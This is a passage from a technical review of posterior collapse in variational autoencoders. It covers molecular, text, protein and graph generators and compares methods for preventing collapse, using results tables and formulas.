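The paper acknowledges that this test is easier than the decoder's real task, which is to separate each molecule from all the others. If a code has a 2.5% chance of fitting each of 1,000 similar molecules better than the molecule it encodes, about 25 of them will fit better on average, even though each pair looks easy to separate. Overlapping codes could therefore still cause some of the failures.

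MoLeR builds a molecule in stages, each time adding an atom or fragment and choosing where to attach it and with what type of bond. When it reconstructed molecules, more than 90% of its first errors were in connecting the fragments, and it rarely began with a fragment that the original molecule lacked. It made about 10 correct steps before its first error, while a full reconstruction needed 49 on average.

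After that error, the decoder had to continue from a partial graph that was not part of the original molecule, a situation that never occurs in training. This is the graph version of the gap between teacher forcing and free-running decoding, and it can ruin a reconstruction even when the latent code is informative.

### Three-dimensional structures

A molecule with a fixed graph can still take many shapes, because parts of it can rotate around single bonds. In *EVA-Flow*, Yan, Sriram and colleagues (2026) built a VAE that generates these shapes for molecules in a vacuum, in water, in a crystal or in the pocket of a protein. The decoder receives the molecular graph and a description of the surroundings as well as the code, so the code only needs to record which of the possible shapes the molecule has.

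The model has 128 latent dimensions for each atom. Its decoder uses flow matching, in which a network moves the atoms from random starting positions towards a realistic shape in small steps, with some noise added at each step. The starting positions and the added noise can produce different shapes even if the latent code has no effect.

The final model had collapsed almost completely, with none of its 128 dimensions active under the usual threshold of 0.01. The group also generated structures with codes from the prior, then again with every code set to zero and all other random draws unchanged. Coverage in the table is the share of test molecules for which at least one of four generated shapes came close to the reference shape.

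| Surroundings | Mean KL term per atom (nats) | Coverage, random codes | Coverage, zero codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 0.0000015 | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Protein pocket | 0.0476 | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Water | 0.0000016 | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Crystal | 0.0000016 | 64.9% | 64.9% |

For a molecule with 40 atoms in a vacuum, the total KL term would be about 0.00006 nats. Protein pockets have a higher mean KL because of a few unusual cases, but their median is as low as in the other settings. The original codes were random draws from the prior, so setting them to zero was a large change and a useful test, but the decoder's results hardly changed.

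The generated shapes still varied despite the collapse. The group generated four shapes per molecule, aligned them, and measured the average distance between matching atoms. The shapes differed by 0.46 ångströms on average in water and by 2.2 in protein pockets. A typical carbon–carbon bond is about 1.5 ångströms long. This variety must have come from the starting positions and the added noise.

The type of decoder made a much larger difference. When the group replaced the flow-matching decoder with one that predicts positions directly, coverage fell to 13% in protein pockets and below 1% in the other three settings. They explain that such a decoder learns to predict the average of the possible shapes, which may not be realistic.

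Although the finished model did not use its code, the code may have helped during training. A second network in EVA-Flow also receives the true atom positions during training and provides starting positions for the decoder. When the group removed both this network and the code, coverage fell in all twelve comparisons that involved pretraining or training on several surroundings, for example from 95% to 77% in water. Because they removed both parts together, the result does not show how much the code contributed.

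Removing only the second network made the code active in three dimensions, with a KL term of up to about 3 nats per atom. But generation became much worse, with coverage in water falling from 93% to 26%. Yan, Sriram and colleagues attribute this to an interaction during optimisation. Prior mismatch could also contribute, since the encoder's codes can reflect the true positions during training, while the codes used for generation are random.

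EVA-Flow supports the view that a collapsed model can generate varied and realistic structures if its decoder is flexible enough. Its decoder always receives the molecular graph, so the result does not show that a collapsed VAE could generate molecules without being given one.

### Where molecular VAEs stand in 2026

MOSES allows a rough comparison between VAEs and newer molecule generators. The table uses results that Kwon and colleagues collected. The second test set contains only molecules whose scaffolds are not in the training data.

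| Model | Type | FCD, main test set | FCD, new scaffolds | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharRNN | Character-level language model | 0.07 | 0.52 | 84% |
| VAE | SMILES VAE | 0.10 | 0.57 | 69% |
| JT-VAE | Graph VAE | 0.40 | 0.94 | 91% |
| GVT | Autoencoder with discrete codes, plus a transformer | 0.16 | – | 61% |
| FragFM | Flow matching on fragments | 0.58 | – | 87% |
| SAFE-GPT | Language model | 0.72 | – | 44% |
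| MolHIT | Graph diffusion | 1.03 | – | 91% |
| DiGress | Graph diffusion | 1.19 | – | 95% |

The figures for the five newer models may belong in the second FCD column. Their scaffold similarity scores of 0.03 to 0.15 are close to the three older models' scores on the set with new scaffolds (0.06 to 0.11) and far below those models' scores on the main test set (0.90 to 0.94). If the newer models' FCDs also come from the new-scaffold set, GVT is clearly better than the original VAE and FragFM is about equal to it. If the columns are correct, the VAE is better than all five.

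On either reading, an old VAE is still competitive at matching the training distribution, and a language model without a latent code does slightly better. One benchmark is not enough to rank the models overall, but these results give no reason to think that generating realistic molecules requires a latent code.

VAEs are also still used as parts of larger systems such as DrugDiff, which trains a diffusion model on a VAE's latent codes. Kwon and colleagues argue that VAEs remain worthwhile because chemists can use the codes to generate variations on a known molecule, move gradually between two molecules and steer the output towards a property. Collapse removes these uses of the code.

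### The cost of collapse in latent-space optimisation

Latent-space optimisation searches for a code that decodes to a molecule with a desired property. A typical search has four steps:

1. Encode a known molecule.
2. Try several codes near its own and decode them.
3. Score the resulting molecules for the property.
4. Move towards the codes with the best scores and repeat.

If the decoder ignores the code, the third step provides no useful information about where to search. With sampled tokens, the search amounts to drawing random molecules and keeping the best. If 1 in 1,000 random molecules has the desired property, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With greedy decoding, every attempt returns the same molecule.

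Many searches also require the result to resemble the starting molecule, but a collapsed decoder cannot take that molecule into account. In the data that Muenkler and colleagues used, only about 3 in 1,000 random pairs had a similarity of 35% or more. A random search would therefore waste almost all its attempts on molecules too different from the starting one.

Reidenbach and colleagues tested this kind of search on 800 molecules, trying to raise each one's drug-likeness score from between 0.7 and 0.8 to at least 0.9 while keeping at least 40% similarity to the starting molecule. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples a group of codes and shifts towards the best ones. The table shows the success rates with a small search budget. The first model is an autoencoder with no penalty on its codes.

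| Model | Latent dimensions | Success after 100 iterations | Success after 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without a penalty | 2,048 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| MolVAE | 2,048 | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| CDDD | 512 | 16% | 38% |
| MolMIM | 512 | 37% | 58% |

The CMA-ES search was much less successful with MolVAE than with MolMIM, although their sample statistics were similar. The comparison does not isolate the effect of lost information, because MolVAE's code has four times as many dimensions as MolMIM's and CMA-ES works less well in high-dimensional spaces. The unpenalised autoencoder did worst, so informative codes are not enough. The search also needs nearby codes to decode to valid and related molecules.

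Results from the earlier SMILES models support this point. Yan and colleagues searched for molecules with a high score, calculated as solubility in fat minus penalties for difficult synthesis and large rings. Their model with a KL weight of 0.1 reached 5.32, close to JT-VAE's 5.30. The best published result for the model by Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues was 1.98. That model reconstructed 44.6% of its inputs, but only 0.7% of its prior samples were valid, so much of its latent space was little use for a search. Yan and colleagues did not run the search on their collapsed model.

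MoLeR performed best in property searches at a middle KL weight, where its reconstruction accuracy was well below its maximum. A code that preserves a molecule's general structure may therefore be enough to guide a search, even if the decoder cannot reconstruct the molecule exactly.

An effective search can also exploit flaws in the score. When Reidenbach and colleagues used MolMIM to raise a similar score for solubility in fat, it found molecules with long carbon chains that score highly but are useless in practice. The average improvement was 28.5 points, but it fell to 9.4 when they limited each improvement to 20 points.

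Chemists can also control a generator without searching its latent space. MolGPT, a language model without a latent code, receives the desired property value at the start of each string. Kwon and colleagues tested how well MolGPT and STAR-VAE generate molecules with a specified level of synthetic difficulty. MolGPT matched the requested values more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 against 0.62, but only half its outputs were valid, compared with 98% for STAR-VAE. Even with invalid outputs counted as failures, about 35% of MolGPT's attempts landed within a tenth of the score's range of the requested value, against 21% for STAR-VAE. A collapsed VAE could also be controlled by supplying the desired property value.

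## Text, proteins and other discrete structures

Nearly all molecular VAEs build their outputs step by step, so evidence about collapse in factorised decoders comes mostly from studies of text, images and proteins. Several of these studies include a baseline that has no latent code but otherwise has the same form as a collapsed VAE. This baseline can be used to estimate how much collapse would hurt performance.

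### Sentences with and without the earlier words

Bowman and colleagues described the first clear case of collapse in text. In nearly all their early training runs, the KL term fell to zero and the VAE performed like an ordinary language model. They got the VAE to use its latent code by gradually raising the KL weight during training and hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder.

They then compared VAEs with language models on the Penn Treebank. In one pair of models, the decoder received the earlier words as usual. In the other, it received only the number of words produced so far in place of the earlier words, which makes it a factorised decoder. The table gives the loss per test sentence in nats.

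| Decoder | Language model | VAE | KL term included in the VAE's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Receives no earlier words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

Each language model has the same form as a fully collapsed VAE with the same decoder. When the decoder could see the earlier words, the code improved reconstruction by 1 nat but added 2 nats to the KL term, so collapse would not have raised the total loss. When the decoder could not see them, the code lowered the total loss by 10 nats. The VAE losses are upper bounds, while the language model losses are exact, so the VAEs may be slightly better than this comparison shows.

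The gap of 35 nats between the two language models roughly estimates the total correlation between the words of a sentence. The code closed less than a third of this gap. Bowman and colleagues could not train any model in which the KL term was larger than the reconstruction loss, and they concluded that the encoder stores only what local word statistics cannot describe.

Models trained on a collection of novels showed this pattern when their sentences were decoded greedily from codes drawn from the prior. When the decoder had received all the earlier words in training, the code carried very little information, and the two printed samples were both short lines of dialogue ending in "he said". Hiding a quarter of the words gave longer and more varied sentences. A decoder that received no earlier words relied on its code the most, but it produced "i i hear some of of of". So a code that carries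 part of the dependence between words is not enough for a factorised decoder to produce grammatical English.

### Filling in missing words

A collapsed text VAE shares the limitations of a language model, which can use only the words that come earlier in the order it generates them. To test this on the novels, Bowman and colleagues trained a VAE and a language model to generate sentences from the last word to the first, then had both fill in the final fifth of each sentence.

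The missing words came first, so the language model had to generate candidates for them before it had processed the rest of the sentence. The VAE could encode the incomplete sentence, fill the gap using the code, and repeat the process with the completed sentence. The group then trained classifiers to distinguish the completed sentences from real ones, a task on which 50% accuracy would be no better than guessing.

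| Classifier | Accuracy on the language model's sentences | Accuracy on the VAE's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only which words occur | 78.3% | 72.4% |
| Reads the words in order | 88.9% | 85.6% |

The latent code helped, but both models' sentences were still easy to detect. The language model tended to produce stock endings such as "he said". Both models used beam search, which keeps only the most likely candidates at each step, so the decoding method probably contributed to the repetition.

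### Similar likelihoods but different greedy samples

*Preventing Posterior Collapse with DVAE for Text Modeling* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a VAE whose decoder processes each text twice during training, once with all the earlier words and once with some of them replaced by an "unknown" token. The second pass makes the latent code more useful, and the group drops this pass near the end of training. DVAE also removes the KL penalty from randomly chosen latent dimensions early in training.

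| Model | Loss on Yahoo (nats) | KL term on Yahoo | Loss on Yelp (nats) | KL term on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 328.0 | – | 356.7 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 328.6 | 0.2 | 357.3 | 0.0 |
| DVAE | 326.5 | 6.3 | 355.9 | 3.9 |

The ordinary VAE collapsed fully on Yelp and almost fully on Yahoo, but its loss was less than 1% higher than DVAE's. Another model in the study, δ-VAE, had a KL term of 3.2 nats on both datasets but zero mutual information between the text and the latent variables, so its KL term came entirely from the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior.

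To test generation, the group trained the models on a set of shorter Yelp reviews, drew 50,000 codes from the prior and decoded them greedily. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated texts matches that of human texts (higher is better). The table also shows how many of every 1,000 word sequences in the output were distinct.

| Model | Mutual information (nats) | Loss (nats) | Distinct sequences per 1,000 | MAUVE |
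|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 0.2 | 34.1 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.8 | 34.2 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| VAE with a KL weight of 0.7 | 2.6 | 34.1 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| DVAE | 5.2 | 34.1 | 7.90 | 0.83 |

The losses are almost equal, so the four models learned the distribution of real reviews about equally well. Their MAUVE scores differ so much because greedy outputs can vary only through the latent code. Sampling the words would probably have narrowed the gap considerably, but the group reports only greedy results. Song, Huang and colleagues write that samples from a collapsed model "will severely lack diversity", but their experiment supports this only for greedy decoding.

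A small example from Polykovskiy and Vetrov isolates the effect of the decoding method. They trained on six-bit strings in which each bit was independently 1 with probability 0.8. An ordinary VAE with an autoregressive decoder collapsed whenever the KL weight was above 0.1. If a collapsed model has learned the right probabilities, greedy decoding always returns `111111`, which makes up 26% of the data, while sampling returns all 64 possible strings at the correct rates.

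Collapse also affects what the codes record about individual reviews. Song, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a review's sentiment from the encoder's means, using 100 labelled examples. Its accuracy was 89.5% with DVAE and 72.0% with the ordinary VAE. It was only 59.3% with the VAE trained at a KL weight of 0.7, even though that model's codes carried more information than the ordinary VAE's. Mutual information measures how much a code records about a text, so a higher value doesn't guarantee that the code records what a user needs, such as sentiment.

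### Latent codes in discrete diffusion

A masked diffusion model generates a sequence by starting with every position hidden and revealing some at each step. A network called the denoiser reads the visible positions and predicts the hidden ones. It predicts all the positions for one step independently, so it loses any dependence between them, although later steps can still depend on earlier results.

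Suppose the data are the ten-bit strings of all 0s or all 1s. Once one bit is visible, a good denoiser can copy it to every other position, so errors arise only in the first step. If that step reveals m bits independently, they all agree with probability 2¹⁻ᵐ. The result is a valid string 1 time in 512 if all ten bits are revealed at once, 1 time in 16 if the first step reveals five, and every time if bits are revealed one at a time.

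Xie, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Autoencoding Discrete Diffusion with Enhanced Dimensional Correlations Modeling*, add a latent code to each step. If xₜ is the current, partly hidden sequence and xₛ is the next one, their model (VADD) uses

$$p(x_s|x_t) = \int \prod_i p(x_s^i|x_t, z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The positions are independent given the code, but averaging over codes makes them dependent. In the equal-bit example, the sign of the code could determine every bit, so a single step would be enough. During generation, the model draws a new code from the prior at each step. During training, an encoder instead produces the code from both the complete sequence and the partly hidden one.

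If the latent code collapses, the formula reduces to that of an ordinary masked diffusion model. The damage to samples then depends on how many positions each step reveals. It is greatest when one step reveals every position, as in a collapsed factorised decoder. Revealing one position per step causes no damage, because the model is then autoregressive in a random order.

Xie and colleagues encountered collapse when they trained on the plain objective, and avoided it by gradually raising the KL weight. A simpler encoder that received only the complete sequence still collapsed severely under this schedule. One possible reason is that such an encoder has no information about which positions are visible to the denoiser, so it incurs a KL penalty for encoding information that the denoiser already has.

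The group did not report samples from the collapsed versions, but they did compare VADD with MDLM, a masked diffusion model. MDLM has nearly the same design without a code, which is what VADD would become if it collapsed. The table gives their Fréchet inception distances on CIFAR-10 photographs. This metric is the image counterpart of the FCD (lower is better).

| Steps | Colour values revealed per step | MDLM, no code | VADD |
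|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 307 | 334.3 | 170.3 |
| 20 | about 154 | 261.3 | 108.7 |
| 50 | about 61 | 140.3 | 64.6 |
| 100 | about 31 | 76.5 | 50.5 |

The advantage of the code shrinks from 164 points to 26 as each step reveals fewer values, as expected from the argument. The code does not completely remove the problem, since VADD's images are also much worse with few steps. On web text, VADD matched MDLM's sample quality with less than half the computation.

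The likelihood results are harder to trust. On a set of news sentences, VADD had a perplexity of 20.53, against 27.70 for MDLM and 20.86 for an autoregressive model trained five times as long. Xie and colleagues suggest that VADD did so well because about 75% of the tokens were padding. But their formula for the likelihood bound seems wrong for a model with a code. For each possible number k of hidden positions, it takes the loss on all k together, divides it by k, and adds up the results.

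This formula is correct for an ordinary denoiser, whose losses at separate positions add up. But with a perfect code and data consisting of ten bits that always match, the loss is 1 bit when all ten positions are hidden and zero otherwise. The formula then gives 0.1 bits, although no model can do better than 1 bit on these data. If the reported perplexities depend on this formula, they overstate VADD's advantage. The comparisons of generated images and texts are not affected.

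### Protein sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Biologists align related proteins in columns so that each column corresponds to the same place in the structure. Some columns vary together, often because the two amino acids touch in the folded protein. For amino acid a at position i and b at position j, the covariance measures this dependence:

$$C_{ij}(a,b) = f_{ij}(a,b) - f_i(a)\,f_j(b).$$

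Here f_ij is how often the two occur together, and f_i and f_j are how often each occurs overall. The covariance is zero if the positions are independent.

*The generative capacity of probabilistic protein sequence models* (McGee, Hauri and colleagues, 2021) compared two VAEs with two simpler models. One is a Potts model, which has an explicit term for every pair of positions. The other is a site-independent model, which only multiplies the frequencies at single positions, so it is identical to the best possible collapsed VAE with a factorised decoder.

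The group fitted a Potts model to real sequences from the kinase family of enzymes and used it to generate a million training sequences. This gave them a known distribution to compare the models with, though it favoured the Potts model. The table shows how closely each model's statistics correlated with the correct ones.

| Model | Pairwise covariances | Log-probabilities of sequences |
|---|---|---|
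| Site-independent | 0 | 0.60 |
| Standard VAE | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSequence, a larger VAE | 0.92 | 0.94 |

A collapsed VAE would therefore lose all the covariances but could still rank sequences moderately well by likelihood. It would also preserve one measure of diversity, the average number of differences between two sequences, because this depends only on the frequencies at single positions. In the real distribution, two kinase sequences typically differ at about 179 positions, and the site-independent model came close to this figure.

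The spread of pairwise differences around that average does change. The site-independent model generated too few pairs of very similar or very different sequences. Equal bits show the same effect in an extreme form. Two random ten-bit training strings differ at five positions on average, as do two samples from a collapsed factorised decoder, but the training strings differ at either none or all ten, while the samples usually differ at between three and seven.

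The VAEs did not reproduce all the dependence either, and their covariances were consistently too small. For combinations of ten positions, the frequencies of the most common combinations had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.5 with the correct frequencies. McGee and colleagues checked that their standard VAE had not collapsed, so collapse cannot explain these errors. They could cause collapse by giving the model more than seven latent dimensions. *Phylogenetic corrections and higher-order sequence statistics in protein families* reports that a transformer trained on many protein families has since done better than Potts models on such higher-order statistics.

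Hawkins-Hooker, Depardieu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating functional protein variants with variational autoencoders*, trained VAEs with both types of decoder on about 70,000 relatives of luciferase, the enzyme that makes some bacteria glow. The VAE with a factorised decoder learned from aligned sequences, and the one with an autoregressive decoder learned from unaligned sequences. The researchers hid 45% of the earlier amino acids from the autoregressive decoder during training so that it would use the latent code.

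The group sampled 3,000 codes from the prior and decoded them greedily. Both VAEs reproduced the covariances reasonably well, but the factorised model did better, while the autoregressive one mainly captured dependence between nearby positions. The baseline, a profile model that treats positions separately, had roughly the right frequencies at single positions but covariances close to zero, much like the site-independent model.

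The profile model recognised 96.8% of the factorised VAE's samples and 99.7% of the autoregressive VAE's as members of the family. When the group trained a factorised VAE on unaligned sequences, the recognition rate fell to 57.3%. In unaligned data, one extra amino acid shifts every amino acid after it, so the code has to record far more. A high recognition rate does not show that a model has learned the dependence between positions, because the profile model does not measure that dependence. A collapsed factorised VAE trained on aligned sequences might also score highly if its outputs were sampled.

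Hawkins-Hooker and colleagues also made some of the proteins in the laboratory. They drew codes close to that of a known luciferase, and 9 of 11 proteins from the factorised VAE glowed, as did 6 of 12 from the autoregressive one. A collapsed model could not generate variants of a chosen protein in this way, but it might still help to screen candidates. The profile model's scores separated glowing from non-glowing proteins with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.96 for the factorised VAE, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

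### Directed acyclic graphs

A directed acyclic graph consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Such graphs can describe the layers of a neural network, or a Bayesian network, in which arrows show how variables depend on one another. In *D-VAE*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) built a VAE for both. Its decoder adds one node at a time and selects which earlier nodes point to it, sampling every choice. Because arrows always point to the newest node, the output cannot contain a loop.

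The table compares D-VAE with a baseline adapted from DeepGMG, an earlier graph generator. It also includes results from *Neural Architecture Optimization with Graph VAE* (2020), which reports the same measures at different stages of training.

| Model | Reconstruction accuracy | Validity | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-VAE, Bayesian networks | 99.94% | 98.84% | 38.98% |
| DeepGMG, Bayesian networks | 47.74% | 98.86% | 57.27% |
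| Graph VAE, 100 epochs | 82.83% | 99.98% | 51.55% |
| Graph VAE, 300 epochs | 99.99% | 100% | 38.56% |

Validity hardly changes with reconstruction accuracy, and uniqueness is lower where reconstruction is better. The test may partly explain the lower uniqueness. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 codes from the prior and decoded each one ten times. A decoder that always returned the same graph for the same code could produce at most 1,000 different graphs in 10,000 decodings, a uniqueness of about 10%. A collapsed decoder ignores the code, so all 10,000 decodings would be independent draws, and collapse could raise the uniqueness score.

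D-VAE's uniqueness score also suggests prior mismatch. If the score comes from the same 10,000 outputs, D-VAE produced almost four different graphs per prior code. But when it decoded the codes of real Bayesian networks, it returned the right graph more than 99.9% of the time. The decoder's output therefore varied much more for codes from the prior than for codes from real networks.

As with molecules, these scores do not show whether the generated graphs follow the training distribution. A collapsed D-VAE could in principle match that distribution because its decoder is autoregressive, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Collapse would certainly remove the ability to search the latent space. Zhang and colleagues used such a search to find a Bayesian network that fitted a test dataset better than any of the 180,000 in the training set.

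### Comparison by type of decoder

The table assumes full collapse and a decoder that has otherwise learned the data well.

| Decoder | What samples keep | What samples lose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, sampled | Frequencies at single positions and the average difference between items | All dependence between positions | Measured in equivalent models without a code, for proteins and text |
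| Masked diffusion, several positions per step | Dependence between positions revealed in different steps | Dependence between positions revealed together | Measured in a nearly equivalent model without a code |
| Autoregressive, sampled | The distribution learned from earlier tokens | Control through the code | Likelihoods measured for text; for directed graphs, follows from the model |
| Any of these with greedy choices and no other randomness | A single output | All variety | Follows from the model; text VAEs close to collapse had very repetitive outputs |

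## How collapse is prevented and what prevention does to samples

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by changing the KL term, the decoder, the training objective, the noise added to each code or, with the extra encoder updates described earlier, only the order of the training steps. Most of these methods improve reconstruction. Their effect on samples generated from the prior is less predictable, because more informative codes often match the prior less well.

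### Changing the KL term

The simplest method is to give the KL term a weight below 1 throughout training. Gradual annealing starts the weight near zero and raises it to 1, so the encoder can learn useful codes before the full penalty applies. Cyclical annealing, which Fu and colleagues proposed, repeats this rise several times. Both schedules end at a weight of 1, so they leave the best solution unchanged but can affect which solution training finds.

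Free bits keeps the weight at 1 but exempts a small amount of KL in each dimension. If Kᵢ is the average KL term of dimension i and m is the allowance, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \sum_i \max(m, K_i).$$

Suppose the free-bits minimum m is 0.5 nats per dimension, and three dimensions have average KL terms of 0.02, 0.4 and 1.3 nats. The ordinary penalty is 1.72 nats, and the free-bits penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.3, or 2.3 nats. Raising the first dimension's KL term from 0.02 to 0.5 would add 0.48 nats to the ordinary penalty but nothing to the free-bits penalty. The encoder can therefore use that dimension even if doing so improves reconstruction only slightly.

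Two other methods keep the KL term above zero. δ-VAE restricts the encoder's distributions so that their KL divergence from the prior is at least a set value δ. BN-VAE rescales the encoder's means to have a standard deviation of γ across the data, which keeps each dimension's average KL term at or above γ²/2.

In *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) compared these methods on Yahoo texts, using 32-dimensional codes and an autoregressive decoder. The held-out loss in the table estimates −log p(x), so it evaluates the distribution that prior samples come from. The last column counts the dimensions in which the codes were distributed much like the prior.

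| Method | KL term (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Reconstruction loss (nats) | Held-out loss (nats) | Dimensions matching the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual annealing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 330.7 | 330.7 | 32 |
| Cyclical annealing | 1.1 | 1.0 | 328.9 | 329.8 | 31 |
| KL weight 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 324.8 | 330.8 | 31 |
| KL weight 0.1 | 83.7 | 9.2 | 289.6 | 369.9 | 0 |
| Free bits, 4 nats in total | 3.9 | 1.8 | 328.4 | 329.8 | 32 |
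| Free bits, 16 nats | 16.1 | 8.5 | 320.8 | 325.7 | 8 |
| Free bits, 49 nats | 50.0 | 9.2 | 296.1 | 344.6 | 0 |
| δ-VAE, δ = 0.15 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 330.6 | 330.5 | 0 |
| BN-VAE, γ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 321.1 | 327.6 | 32 |
| BN-VAE, γ = 1.8 | 51.3 | 9.2 | 308.6 | 343.5 | 0 |

Gradual annealing over ten epochs ended in full collapse, and the cyclical schedule helped only slightly. δ-VAE exactly met its target of 4.8 nats (32 dimensions at 0.15 nats each), but its codes carried no information, as in the text experiments described earlier.

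Free bits with an allowance of 16 nats gave the lowest held-out loss, 5 nats below the collapsed model's. Stronger settings kept improving reconstruction but raised the held-out loss far above the collapsed model's. The group reported no error bars, so differences of about 1 nat mean little.

### Changing the decoder

Bowman and colleagues hid some of the earlier words from the decoder during training, which makes the code more useful but can weaken the decoder as a language model. A related method lets the decoder read only the last few tokens, so the code has to capture longer-range dependencies.

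Limiting how far back the decoder reads prevents collapse only if the data contain dependence beyond that range. In a string of ten equal bits, a decoder that reads a single earlier bit can still copy it along the string, so it needs no code. Suppose instead that only the first and tenth bits always match and the eight between them are independent coin tosses. If the decoder reads just the previous two bits, a collapsed model needs 10 bits per string. Recording the shared bit with the Gaussian encoder from the earlier example reduces this to about 9.4 bits, so the ELBO favours using the code.

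The ends don't match in about 10% of this model's prior samples, compared with 50% after collapse. A decoder that read the whole prefix could avoid the error without any latent code. Limiting the decoder's context can therefore prevent collapse and still produce worse samples than a collapsed model whose decoder reads the whole prefix.

Skip connections feed the code directly into later layers of the decoder. In the Yahoo experiments by Zhang and colleagues, they gave a KL term of 5.0 nats and eight active units, but the held-out loss was only 0.6 nats better than under collapse. Menon and colleagues list a similar model, trained on Yahoo without annealing, that had a KL term of 0.22 nats. The benefit of skip connections may therefore depend on the training schedule.

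Other methods build a decoder whose output must depend on the code. Wang and colleagues' decoder outputs the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, the slope of a strictly convex function always increases, so two different codes never give the same output, though the outputs can still be nearly identical.

*Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* adds a minimum sensitivity L:

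$$\lVert f(z) - f(z')\rVert \ge L\,\lVert z - z'\rVert.$$

The decoder adds L‖z‖²/2 to the convex function, which adds Lz to its gradient. In the simplest case, the decoder outputs Lz plus noise with a variance of 1, and the code carries ½ ln(1 + L²) nats, which is 0.11 nats for L = 0.5 and 1.63 nats for L = 5.

The paper tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, with a prior made of ten groups:

| L | KL term (nats) | Held-out loss (nats) | Prior samples, judged by eye |
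|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 237.3 | Clear images, but no group for bags |
| 1.5 | 11.0 | 234.4 | All ten kinds of clothing, with variety in each |
| 5 | 14.3 | 243.7 | Poor images |

A moderate constraint thus improved the samples, but a strong one left the decoder too inflexible to fit the data. Training also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of parameters. When Song and colleagues used this kind of decoder on MNIST with a single Gaussian prior, they still saw some malformed digits.

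### Changing the objective

The KL term penalises information in the code and mismatch with the prior together. Adding the mutual information I(x;z) to the ELBO cancels the penalty on information:

$$\mathrm{ELBO} + I(x;z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The result can exceed the average of log p(x), so a higher value no longer guarantees a better model of the data.

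Because mutual information is hard to calculate, Menon and colleagues encourage it with the classifier described earlier, which matches the codes in a batch to their inputs. With a batch of 32 texts, this can guarantee at most ln 32 (about 3.5) nats of information.

On Omniglot, three versions of the classifier raised the KL term from 1.5 nats to between 6.3 and 7.7. They slightly lowered the held-out loss, from 89.41 nats to between 89.16 and 89.24. On Yahoo, the version that shares layers with the encoder added 6% to training time, while He and colleagues' extra encoder updates made training take 3.6 times as long. Another version of the classifier clearly worsened the held-out loss on Yahoo.

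The Mutual Information Machine replaces the ELBO altogether. Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2019), in *MIM*, start from two ways to produce a pair of an item and a code. One encodes a real item, and the other decodes a code from the prior. Training draws pairs in both ways and raises the probability that both the encoder's and the decoder's joint distributions give to them. This pushes down the joint entropy

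$$H(x,z) = H(x) + H(z) - I(x;z),$$

which rewards informative codes but also codes that form tight clusters. (MolMIM applies the same idea to molecules.) On MNIST with an autoregressive decoder and a standard Gaussian prior, a variant of the method had a held-out loss of 115.0 nats, against 79.0 for a VAE with the same networks. Livne and colleagues attribute the poor likelihood and samples to the clusters.

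The latent-reconstruction loss of Song and colleagues works in the opposite direction to ordinary reconstruction. Training decodes a code z, encodes the output, and penalises the distance between the new mean and the original code:

$$L_{\text{LR}} = \lVert \mu(D(z)) - z\rVert^2.$$

Here D(z) is the decoder's output and μ is the encoder's mean. If two codes gave the same output, the encoder could not recover both, so the loss trains the decoder to change its output whenever the code changes. The loss's weight starts at zero because the model could otherwise learn to recover codes without learning to reconstruct the data.

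| Data | Training | Share of dimensions active | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Ordinary VAE | 6% | 2.3 |
| Omniglot | With latent reconstruction | 86% | 7.8 |
| CelebA | Ordinary VAE | 47% | 40.9 |
| CelebA | With latent reconstruction | 100% | 63.9 |

The KL term increases only modestly given how many more dimensions become active. On CelebA, the convex-gradient decoder also made every dimension active, but its KL term was 307.7 nats. The new loss is lower when the encoder can recover the code from the output, whether or not the output looks realistic. Song and colleagues show some prior samples but do not score them, so the effect on generation remains uncertain.

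### Changing the noise in the code

In *λ-VAE* (July 2026), Demisse changes only the step that draws a code:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)^{\lambda}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \lambda \ge 1.$$

As described earlier, this reduces the decoder's noise, while the KL term still uses the original σ. The early SMILES models with reduced noise used the same loophole, but λ-VAE adjusts the noise separately in each dimension:

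$$\lambda_i = \max\left(1,\; \frac{\ln(1 - 1/\delta)}{2\ln\sigma_i}\right).$$

The user chooses δ, a number above 1 that is unrelated to the δ in δ-VAE. Substituting λᵢ into the noise shows that the rule lowers any noise above √(1 − 1/δ) to that value, whatever σᵢ is. The limit is 0.40 for δ = 1.19 and 0.10 for δ = 1.01.

On black-and-white MNIST images with a 30-dimensional code, the number of collapsed dimensions fell from 16 in an ordinary VAE to 1 with δ = 1.01. The reported loss also fell, from 97.2 to 78.4 nats, but this improvement may not be real. The paper reports a σ of about 0.4 after training, so with noise of 0.10 the KL term would be about 39 nats too low, about twice the reported improvement.

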